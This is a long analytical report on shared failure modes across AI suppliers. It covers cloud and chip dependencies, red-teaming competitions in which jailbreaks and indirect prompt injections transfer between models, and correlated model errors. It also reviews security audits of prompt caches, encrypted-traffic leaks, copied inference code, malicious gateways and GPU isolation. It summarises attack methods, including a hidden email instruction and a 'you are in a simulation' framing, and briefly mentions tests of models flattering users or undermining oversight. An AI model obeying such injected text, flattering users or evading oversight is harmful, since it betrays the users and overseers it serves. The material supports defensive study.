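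Company announcements show some of the dependencies on cloud suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to rent computing from Amazon, the main cloud supplier of its rival Anthropic. Anthropic agreed the same month to rent from Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing supplier. Each developer became less dependent on a single cloud, but the two now had more suppliers in common. Such announcements rarely include the facts needed to judge whether customers are safer, such as which data centres serve live traffic and whether the other sites could take over. A fault at a site used for training might delay the next model without affecting users of the current one.

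A map of dependencies that lists only cloud providers would be misleading, because developers also depend on chips. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a flaw in one design need not affect its whole service. Two developers that use separate clouds may both depend on Nvidia, so a flaw in its chips could affect both.

British regulators and firms have started to study the concentration of AI suppliers from the customers' side, through a consortium run by the Bank of England and the FCA. In June 2026, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), an informal survey within the members' professional network suggested that concentration arises mainly among the companies that provide models and computing, where there are few alternatives. Members concluded that firms still need a shared picture of their AI suppliers. According to the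 Bank's record of an earlier meeting, in February, members had also noted that firms can suffer correlated failures even when their underlying models differ.

### What the maps leave out

All of these sources rely on what companies know about themselves. In the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents claimed deep technical knowledge of the AI systems they had built, but only 24% claimed it for systems they had bought. For the most important bought systems, 81% relied on contracts and assurances from the supplier. A firm that doesn't know how a system works may also not know what infrastructure it runs on.

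The biggest gap is the supplier's own suppliers. Suppose ten banks buy chatbots from five software companies, two banks to each company, and all five chatbots run on the same model. A survey of the banks would show a healthy market in which no supplier has more than 20%, but if the model failed, all ten banks would lose their chatbots. Similarly, a bank that used ChatGPT in November 2025 might well have listed OpenAI as a supplier without listing Cloudflare. The DORA form partly corrects this, but a bank can enter only the subcontractors it knows about.

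Maps of these dependencies also go out of date. The British survey runs every two years, but AI suppliers often change their products at short notice, a complaint the Bank of England recorded in the consortium's February minutes. A software company could move its chatbots to another developer's model in an afternoon, and every bank using them would have a new dependency without signing a new contract.

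The 79% for the top three cloud providers is a share of relationships, so a bank's payment system and another bank's experimental chatbot may count equally. The total also doesn't show how the three providers divide it, which someone choosing one provider to test would need to know. A fault at the largest provider could affect three-quarters of the relationships if the split were 75%, 2% and 2%, but only about a quarter if the three had roughly equal shares.

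Market share doesn't show how hard it would be for customers to leave a supplier. A popular model may be fairly easy to replace if customers reach it through a gateway that also offers its rivals, although they would still have to check that their prompts work on the new model. A supplier with 2% of the market may be the only one that makes a certain part. Lewis Silkin reports that firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested their plans for leaving.

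Firms that honestly report how quickly they could replace a provider can still be wrong if many of them plan to use the same rival, because its spare capacity is limited. Suppose 100 firms each correctly report that they could, on their own, move to the same rival within a day. If it has room for only 20, the other 80 will be left without a replacement when they all try to move. No firm can discover this from its own records, but the rival could if it knew how many firms had named it as their backup. A tester could also find out by asking several firms to switch on the same morning.

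## Experiments that put the same attacks to several developers' models

Two models can have the same weakness even if their developers share no supplier, because the developers may have used similar data and methods. Testers can find such weaknesses, which a register of contracts wouldn't show, by trying the same attack on each model.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to attacks that transfer from one model to another. The researchers wrote a program that searched for strings of near-gibberish that made a chatbot comply with a forbidden request when added to it. The program tuned the strings on small open models, but some also worked on commercial chatbots, often on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. More than 2,000 people took part in the DEF CON exercise that August, but they chose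 their own attacks, so the exercise was a poor measure of transfer.

Tuned strings now transfer poorly between developers' models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings tuned on Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, against seven other models. The more general strings worked 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 36% of the time on Alibaba's larger Qwen3-32B. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks written in ordinary language have had more success.

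### The 2025 agent competition

On 8 March 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, began a month-long open competition to attack 22 AI agents. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, such as by sending email or moving money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, all with simulated tools. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the contestant had to get it to reveal another patient's records. In another, the agent sold insulin under a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and the contestant had to make it charge $350.

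Almost 2,000 contestants made about 1.8 million attempts to break the models, and about 62,000 succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names. They paid $171,800 in prizes, some for the number of successes and others for speed or for being first to break a model. An AI system judged each claimed success, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

Gray Swan (2025) published the number of successes and chats for every model. The table groups its results by developer.

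| Developer | Models | Successful attacks per 100 chats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2.4 to 4.8 |
| Cohere | 1 | 3.7 |
| xAI | 1 | 4.1 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.9 and 6.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | 6.2 |
| Not named | 7 | 3.0 to 4.6 |

Gray Swan withheld the names of seven models at their developers' request. Google and Amazon supplied models, but none of the named models are theirs, so theirs were presumably among the seven. A customer choosing a backup would need those names.

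Gray Swan's figures give an overall attack success rate of about 3.5%, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average of 12.7%. The difference may be because Gray Swan divided successes by chats and the paper divided them by "user sessions". Contestants broke every model in every scenario, and even a low success rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. The most robust model's rate was 1.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

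The leaderboard is a cruder sign of how much the models' weaknesses overlapped. The top five contestants each had 924 "unique breaks". If a unique break means one scenario on one model, each contestant had beaten 95% of the 968 possible combinations. They may have used different attacks on different models, so this doesn't measure transfer. It does suggest that switching models would give a customer little protection against a skilled attacker.

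The organisers chose 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models to measure how often attacks transfer from one model to another. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, had not been in the competition. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks got a model to break its rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, they succeeded against most models in nearly all scenarios. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

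One attack template could be reused by changing only the harmful request. It worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

### The competition on hidden instructions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that contestants in the agent competition succeeded 27.1% of the time when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a log file, and 5.7% of the time when they addressed the agent directly. Hiding instructions this way is called indirect prompt injection. It is a particular worry for joint failure because one poisoned web page can reach agents from every developer.

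In the last quarter of 2025, Gray Swan held a competition limited to these attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks, attacking 13 models from nine developers in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent sorted a user's email, and a marketing message contained a hidden instruction to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the agent's summary.

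An attack usually had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge scored whether the agent's reply kept the user from noticing. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn.

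There were 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, followed by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed 4.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5%. Contestants beat Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all of them. (The totals leave out a pilot round with four scenarios.)

Differences in set-up make the ranking less exact than it looks. Three models could not process images and skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a screen. Gemini failed particularly often in those scenarios, at 16.2%, but would have ranked last without them too. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini, Kimi K2 or Haiku. Attacks succeeded about half as often in coding scenarios, which the organisers built from real transcripts, as in scenarios with tools such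 as email and shopping. This suggests that a more realistic harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, may lower the measured rate.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions, reports a success rate of 19.6% according to an AI judge and 15.4% according to a fixed rule. If one judge scores every model, the judge is itself a shared component. If it consistently counts one kind of harmless reply as a successful attack, models that gave that kind of reply will seem to have failed together.

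### When one attack beats several models

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models plus two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. Four of the 15 models could not process images, so they were tested on only 2,449 of the attacks. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

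Attacks transferred much better in some directions than in others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, draws the same conclusion in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

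Eckhardt and Lee's theory of software failures would predict this. The few attacks that beat a robust model tend to be strong, so they also beat most other models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that such attacks exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Attacks that beat the most robust model are therefore good ones for a tester with a limited budget to try on the others, though 44 attacks from one competition are a small sample.

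Attacks also fail unpredictably on the model they were written for. On the Claude and GPT models, a successful attack worked again at least half the time, but many repeats failed. If an attack works 60% of the time on its original model and 50% of the time on another, it has transferred almost completely, even though half the attempts failed. Published transfer rates are therefore hard to interpret without the success rate on the original model. Dziemian and colleagues also included each model's own attacks in its transfer rate, which can inflate the figure. The 2.5% for Opus is about 67 successes, and the 44 attacks written for Opus probably account for a third of them or more.

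Many of the attacks were near copies of one another. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks by the similarity of their wording and found one cluster of 63 that had succeeded against nine models in 21 scenarios. One contestant wrote all 63, each time telling the agent that it was inside a simulation. This is good evidence that a single idea can work against many developers' models, but the 63 attacks count as roughly one trial when estimating a joint failure rate.

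*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports much less transfer. People competed to trick an AI payment agent into paying forbidden recipients. Uchibeke then replayed their attacks on 14 models from eight developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. When the rules allowed payments to only some recipients, 73 of 2,809 attacks beat at least one model, and only one beat five. His company develops a safeguard that the paper evaluates, but he counted forbidden transfers directly from the agents' actions and released the data.

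The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dziemian and colleagues replayed only attacks that had already succeeded, while Uchibeke replayed everything contestants had typed, most of which beat no model. His figures are also far from what independent failures would produce. If the 14 models failed independently and equally often, 73 successful attacks out of 2,809 would mean that each attack had about a 0.2% chance of beating any given model. The chance that even one of the 2,809 would beat five models would then be less than one in a million. Uchibeke's description, "weak transfer", can be correct even when the joint failure ratio is very high.

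His study also shows that the results depend heavily on how failure is defined. At one level of the game, 809 of 1,293 prompts led all 14 models to request a payment. Every one of those prompts ended in a payment to an approved recipient, which the rules allowed, but a tester who counted every request as a failure would report that all 14 models had failed.

Tests that replay fixed text do not cover attackers who adapt. For *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers trained a language model to write hidden instructions that would fool one frontier model, then used it against others. It did well against these other models, while a standard attack with fixed wording almost never worked. An attacker's skill can evidently transfer between models even when a particular text does not, so two models with no failing prompts in common may still be vulnerable to the same attacker.

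### Why attacks transfer

A language model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations, before it replies. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025; also titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*) tested whether jailbreaks transfer between models with similar representations.

They needed a way to compare models whose lists have different lengths. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 others whose representations were closest to it. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links that both have, divided by the number that either has:

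similarity = (links in both models) / (links in at least one model)

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, 50 of every 150 distinct links are shared, so the similarity is one third. The measure uses only harmless prompts, so it doesn't just reflect whether two models refuse the same things.

Angell and colleagues then tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, running each prompt ten times per model. They defined a jailbreak's strength as the average harmfulness of the ten replies, and counted it as successful if the most harmful reply scored at least half the maximum. A jailbreak's strength on one model was never a poor predictor of its success on another when the two models had very similar representations. Results varied for less similar pairs, and some jailbreaks still transferred well. Similar representations therefore seem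 to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

A correlation like this could have some other cause, such as shared training data. Angell and colleagues therefore increased the similarity directly through distillation, training models to imitate the answers that models from other families gave to harmless requests. The distilled models' representations became more like those of the models they imitated, and jailbreaks designed for the distilled models worked better on the imitated ones. This is stronger evidence that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer, although it comes from three pairs of fairly small models, and distillation may change other things too.

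The result fits the 2023 experiments. Zou, Wang and colleagues tuned their strings on small models, some of which had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and suggested that this was one reason the strings worked so well on GPT-3.5. The result also makes shared components harder to find. A developer that trains on a rival's published answers acquires a dependency without signing a contract, so a survey of suppliers would miss it.

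Some models are more visibly linked because they share a base model. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models trained further for particular uses from the same version of Meta's Llama 2. The base model's representations alone let researchers predict, with about 75% accuracy or better, which jailbreaks would work on a derived model they had not yet examined. An attacker who can download the base model therefore has a head start against every product built on it.

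Even so, models that share an ancestry or developer can differ in how vulnerable they are to the same attacks. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model from the same company.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

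| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would converge on them too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs with similar characteristics, and two models with the same basic design did so about 8 points more often. On HELM, the difference for models from the same company was only 2 points.

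Accuracy mattered more among the HELM models. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Kim and colleagues conclude that good models are converging even when they come from different companies. If so, a customer who picks the two best models is likely to get unusually similar mistakes from both.

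Errors in the answer key may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the correct answer and be marked as making the same error. Kim and colleagues found a similar link with accuracy in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well people's CVs matched job descriptions. The answer key there was human ratings, which are also open to dispute.

They used the CVs to simulate hiring by 20 firms, each of which chose a model at random to rank the applicants for a job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random and unrelated, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation about 20% got none, a joint failure ratio of more than 60. Some of that overlap is reasonable, because any competent model would reject applicants who are a poor match for the job.

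Agreement on wrong answers matters most to people who combine several models by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, those that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong, at least one model answered correctly.

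How well failover works depends on how often every model fails on the same input, whether or not the wrong answers match. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of those, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, while on others their answers were spread almost as if chosen at random. The models were older than today's, and the questions were ordinary exam questions, not designed to defeat several models at once.

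### Tests that developers and governments ran together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual outer safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors and scheming. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviors such as flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight.

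The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They also declined many factual questions that OpenAI's models answered, sometimes wrongly. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with misuse. OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, since each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. Anthropic also found that every model except o3 flattered users to some degree, which was the closest finding to a shared weakness. The companies had set out to check each other's blind spots, and they did not report how often the same prompt worked against models from both.

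Governments have concentrated on whether they can test models in the same way. The international network of AI safety institutes ran its first joint exercise in November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean experts tested one of Meta's Llama models. Small differences in method changed the results, which showed that teams need to agree on a test harness before they compare scores. Because the exercise covered only one model, it could not test whether attacks transfer between models.

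Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, in which the participants put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open models in ten languages. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of AI judges, which sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, both varied with the language and the kind of harm. A test in English alone could therefore miss a weakness that two models share in Telugu or Swahili. However, switching languages rarely worked in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, where such attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the most successful strategy. A third exercise, in mid-2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of private information and hacking, and the participants chose to focus more on their methods than on the scores.

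Some comparisons made under identical conditions help show whether an attacker can break at least one model, rather than whether all the models fail together. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", which is true for someone seeking forbidden help, who needs to jailbreak only one model. The subtitle doesn't describe the risk to a business with several backups, which loses its service only when all of them fail.

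The American voluntary framework of August 2026 measures how well AI models can hack, so it does not test for shared weaknesses either. It follows an executive order of 2 June and invites developers to have their models assessed before release, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Gray Swan competitions come closest to a joint search for shared weaknesses, and developers have helped to design and pay for them. Anthropic proposed the one that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Afterwards, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models, while the British and American institutes received everything. So only the institutes and Gray Swan can see in full which attacks worked against several companies' private models. The designers of a joint test would have to decide who should be told about such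 attacks.

### Similar models on separate servers

Researchers who compare models try to test them in isolation. Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to turn off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs. Uchibeke called each developer's own API instead of going through a gateway, to be sure which version of a model had answered. These choices make sense for comparing models, but they exclude some of the components that several AI services might share. If five developers bought the same flawed filter, neither experiment would reveal the flaw.

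During the competition on hidden instructions, Meta's SecAlign 70B became unavailable for a time because of a problem with its API, and the count of successful attacks on it stopped rising. Dziemian and colleagues mention this infrastructure failure in a footnote to explain a flat stretch in a graph. In a shared-component test, the outage would have been the result, and the testers would have checked which other models went down with it.

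The competition also did not test whether models fail at the same time, because contestants attacked different models on different days and the organisers replayed the attacks after it had ended. An attack that beat two models shows that both are vulnerable to it, but not that both would fail in the same hour, or that a third model could take on their customers. Suppose an attack works half the time on each of two models, and chance alone decides whether a given attempt succeeds. One simultaneous attempt on both would then succeed on both a quarter of the time. But if thousands of agents running the two models read two web pages with the same hidden instruction, some agents of each kind would almost certainly obey it.

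The results also go out of date as developers replace their models. Gray Swan has responded by repeating the competition, with five more rounds by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public contest against production agent harnesses, the software that runs agents in real products. Such a contest could reveal a flaw in software that several products share, provided the organisers record which part of each product failed as well as which model it used.

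## Security audits of shared software, APIs and hardware

In autumn 2024, researchers at Stanford tested nine companies that sold access to nearly identical small Llama models. One customer could learn something about what another had typed at five of the companies, and the researchers found no sign of this at the other four. A red team that attacked only the model would have missed the difference, because the leak came from how the companies ran it.

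These audits check many providers for the same flaw. They cover layers that Gray Swan's competitions left out, from the API down to the chip.

### Reply times that reveal a shared cache

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can start to reply. Many prompts begin with the same long block of instructions, so providers often save the results of processing that block and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. This technique, called prompt caching, makes the reply start sooner. If a provider keeps one cache for all its customers, an unusually quick start suggests that someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

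Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for caches at 17 providers. To test whether strangers shared one, they used two accounts, in different organisations where the provider allowed it:

1. The first account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times.
2. The second account, playing the attacker, sent a prompt whose first 95% was the same and measured how long the reply took to start.
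3. For comparison, they also measured this delay for completely new random prompts.
4. They collected 250 delays of each kind, in random order.

The chance that two random prompts share even their first 15 letters is less than 1 in 10²⁵, so a new prompt would not match the cache by accident.

If the accounts don't share a cache, both sets of delays come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any time t, let H(t) be the share of replies to repeated openings that had started by then, and N(t) the share of replies to new prompts. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

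D = maximum over t of [H(t) − N(t)]

If 80% of replies to repeated openings start within 0.3 seconds and only 40% of the others do, the gap D is at least 0.4. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it suits network delays, which are erratic. Gu and colleagues reported a cache only if chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 delays of each kind, that threshold requires a D of roughly 0.27 or more.

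The audit detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all customers of at least one model: OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic shared its cache only within a customer's own organisation, as its documentation stated. OpenAI did the same for its chat model, but it shared a cache among all customers of a different product, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search.

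The harm was probably modest. An attacker could check a guess about how someone's prompt began, but Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt, because one wrong token (a word or part of a word) makes the match fail. The signal also disappeared when prompts were short.

A provider that passed the test might still have had a cache. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens that came from its cache, but Gu and colleagues could not detect a timing difference.

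### Encrypted traffic that reveals the topic

Providers can also share a weakness because they follow the same practice. Most chatbots stream their replies, sending tokens as the model produces them. Encryption hides the text but not its length, so anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wifi, can see the size and timing of each piece of the reply.

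*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether the size and timing of encrypted traffic reveal what a conversation is about. The two Microsoft researchers studied 28 models served by 11 companies. They sent every model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the traffic and tested them on versions of the question held back from training.

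The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, where 100% means perfect separation of the two groups. (The paper's text puts these 17 above 98%, but its table shows only 12 that high.) Google's models scored 82% to 84% and Amazon's 71% to 78%. Google sent tokens in large batches, which hides detail, but one Amazon model sent them one at a time, so batching can't fully explain the lower scores.

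The result also depended on which company served the model. GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% when OpenAI served it and 93.4% when Microsoft did, so a customer could change the risk by switching providers.

An eavesdropper would usually be looking for something rare. McDonald and Bar Or projected that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, the classifiers could find at least 5% to 20% of the target conversations on 17 models without a single false alarm. They advise caution about this projection, and their own figures give strong reason for it. For several models, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier is set to catch more conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would produce that drop. By the 3/n rule, no false alarms in 2,300 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 780.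 At that rate, the eavesdropper would get about 13 false alarms for every money-laundering conversation in the traffic, whether or not the classifier detected that conversation.

Companies can hide the sizes by adding random padding to each piece. According to McDonald and Bar Or, Cloudflare did this in its AI products in March 2024, after researchers published an earlier attack based on packet sizes. OpenAI and Microsoft added similar padding more than a year later, only after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them. In a test on GPT-4o mini, padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak is probably too small for a practical attack with current techniques.

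### One mistake copied between programs

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students who worked separately made similar mistakes. Different inference programs can also share a mistake because engineers sometimes copy the code that contains it.

In 2024 the security firm Oligo Security examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its models. The program accepted messages from the network without checking who had sent them, and unpacked them with a tool that can also execute commands, so anyone able to reach the program could take control of the server. Oligo then found nearly identical code, a pattern it called ShadowMQ, in four other inference programs: vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. A note at the top of the faulty SGLang file credited vLLM as its source, and Max Server's developers had borrowed from both. Oligo does not trace Nvidia's code to another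 project, and Nvidia's engineers may have made the mistake independently.

Copied code is easy to miss on a dependency map. A company that searched its servers for vLLM would not find the code that SGLang copied from it, and patching vLLM would not fix the copy.

Oligo's evidence on how many services were at risk is weaker. It found thousands of open internet connections that used the same messaging software, but many kinds of program use that software, and Oligo says only that some of the connections clearly belonged to working inference servers. It also lists companies that have adopted SGLang, including xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but does not say which of them kept the program off the public internet, which would have made them much safer. Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The severity of the original flaw is also unclear,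 since The Hacker News (2025) gives two scores for it, 6.3 and 9.3.

A researcher at Orca Security later found three more flaws of this type in SGLang, two of which let an outsider run code without logging in. The maintainers had not replied when Orca published its account, but CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists a later version of SGLang that fixes these flaws. CERT/CC then reported two similar flaws in separate notices, one in another part of the program and one in a backup feature, which it says an operator has to switch on. Neither flaw had a patch when its notice appeared, and the maintainers had not responded.

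### Gateways and agent protocols

A gateway can read and change everything that passes through it, because the customer's encrypted connection ends there and the gateway opens a separate one to the model's provider. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider signs its replies in a way that would let the customer detect a change.

Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid gateways, bought through online shops such as Taobao, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid gateway and eight free ones inserted malicious code into replies. Agents act on the replies they receive, so this code might run without anyone reading it. Seventeen gateways used cloud passwords the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's account.

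An honest gateway may pass traffic to a less honest or less secure one. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoys. The traffic they received included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and exposed 99 sets of credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was already acting without asking for human approval.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no inserted code in 3,332 replies from 20 gateways that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results. If 2% of gateways insert code, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, a group of 20 will include no such gateway about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent only harmless, self-contained requests, so they could have missed a gateway that inserts code only when an agent has valuable credentials.

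Wu and colleagues did find other differences from the official services. Answers to factual questions differed suspiciously at seven of the ten cheaper gateways and two of the ten others, a gap that chance would produce about 7% of the time. Five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. Four sent back tool requests even though the customer had switched tools off, but no gateway did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. The verdict on answer quality also changed for seven of 35 combinations of gateway and model, so even a careful audit can go out of date within weeks.

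Liu and colleagues drew their gateways from informal markets, while Wu and colleagues included only gateways that had an English website and accepted payment by card or PayPal. Neither sample was random, so their rates provide little evidence about a large gateway such as OpenRouter.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic created for connecting agents to tools. One of its connection methods starts a program on the computer that runs the agent. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, an attacker can run commands on that computer if a product lets untrusted text into the settings for this step. The firm, which sells security software, ran commands this way on six live platforms, and it lists rival coding tools as vulnerable, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor. Anthropic denies that there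 is a flaw.

Anthropic confirmed the behaviour but declined to change the protocol. It considers the default secure and holds developers responsible for checking the text they pass to it. This leaves developers to fix each product that uses the method, and some will presumably do so badly or not at all. The large download numbers in OX Security's title are a poor measure of the risk, since they include repeat installations and products that never pass on untrusted text.

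### Customers who share a GPU

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine. They use containers, software packages that keep each program's files and data apart. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU, and many cloud AI services rely on it.

In 2024 the security firm Wiz reported a flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit that let a malicious container break out and reach other customers' data. Wiz warned that the danger was greatest for AI services that run customers' own containers. Several cloud providers were vulnerable, and in some cases Wiz could have taken over a whole cluster of machines shared by different customers. Nvidia fixed these problems by version 1.17.4. In July 2025 Wiz announced another container escape, which affected every version up to 1.17.7, according to The Hacker News (2025). Companies that had installed only the earlier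 fix were therefore exposed until they upgraded to 1.17.8. Wiz is owned by Google, which competes with other cloud providers.

Some Nvidia chips provide stronger separation by dividing the GPU itself into partitions. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a leak between partitions on the GH200, a module that joins a GPU to an ordinary processor. The module counts how often the GPU uses each block of the processor's memory and moves heavily used blocks closer to the GPU. All partitions share the counters and the software that moves the blocks, so a program in one partition can detect activity in another by timing how long its own blocks take to move. Two cooperating programs could exchange about 8,500 bits a second this way. A spying program could usually identify the language model running in another partition, and could estimate how many tokens the model had processed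 with an average error of 4.6.

Rowhammer attacks can alter data as well as reveal it. A program reads part of a memory chip so intensively that bits change in neighbouring parts, which may hold another customer's data. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that the attack was practical on Nvidia GPUs but did not cover those with error-correcting memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) used the technique to give the attacking program unauthorised privileges. *GPUThor* (2026) extended Rowhammer to GPUs with error correction.

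These hardware studies test a few chip models, usually from one maker, and don't compare many cloud providers. They matter for a joint test because Nvidia makes almost 90% of cloud GPUs, according to *GPUHammer*. But the attacker has to share a GPU with the victim, and a Rowhammer attack also requires their data to be in the same bank of memory. An AI developer that rents whole machines doesn't share its GPUs with other customers. To know which services are exposed, testers would need each cloud's rules for placing customers on machines, not just a list of who uses Nvidia chips.

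### How quickly companies fixed the flaws

The audits give a partial record of how the industry deals with a weakness that several companies share.

| Flaw | What researchers examined | When they reported it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt caching | 17 API providers | October 2024 | At least five of the eight providers contacted made changes |
| Whisper Leak | 28 models served by 11 companies | From June 2025 | OpenAI and xAI acted in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October; others declined or did not reply |
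| ShadowMQ | Six inference programs | From 2024 | Meta issued a fix in October 2024, vLLM and Nvidia in May 2025, Modular in June 2025; SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve had none |
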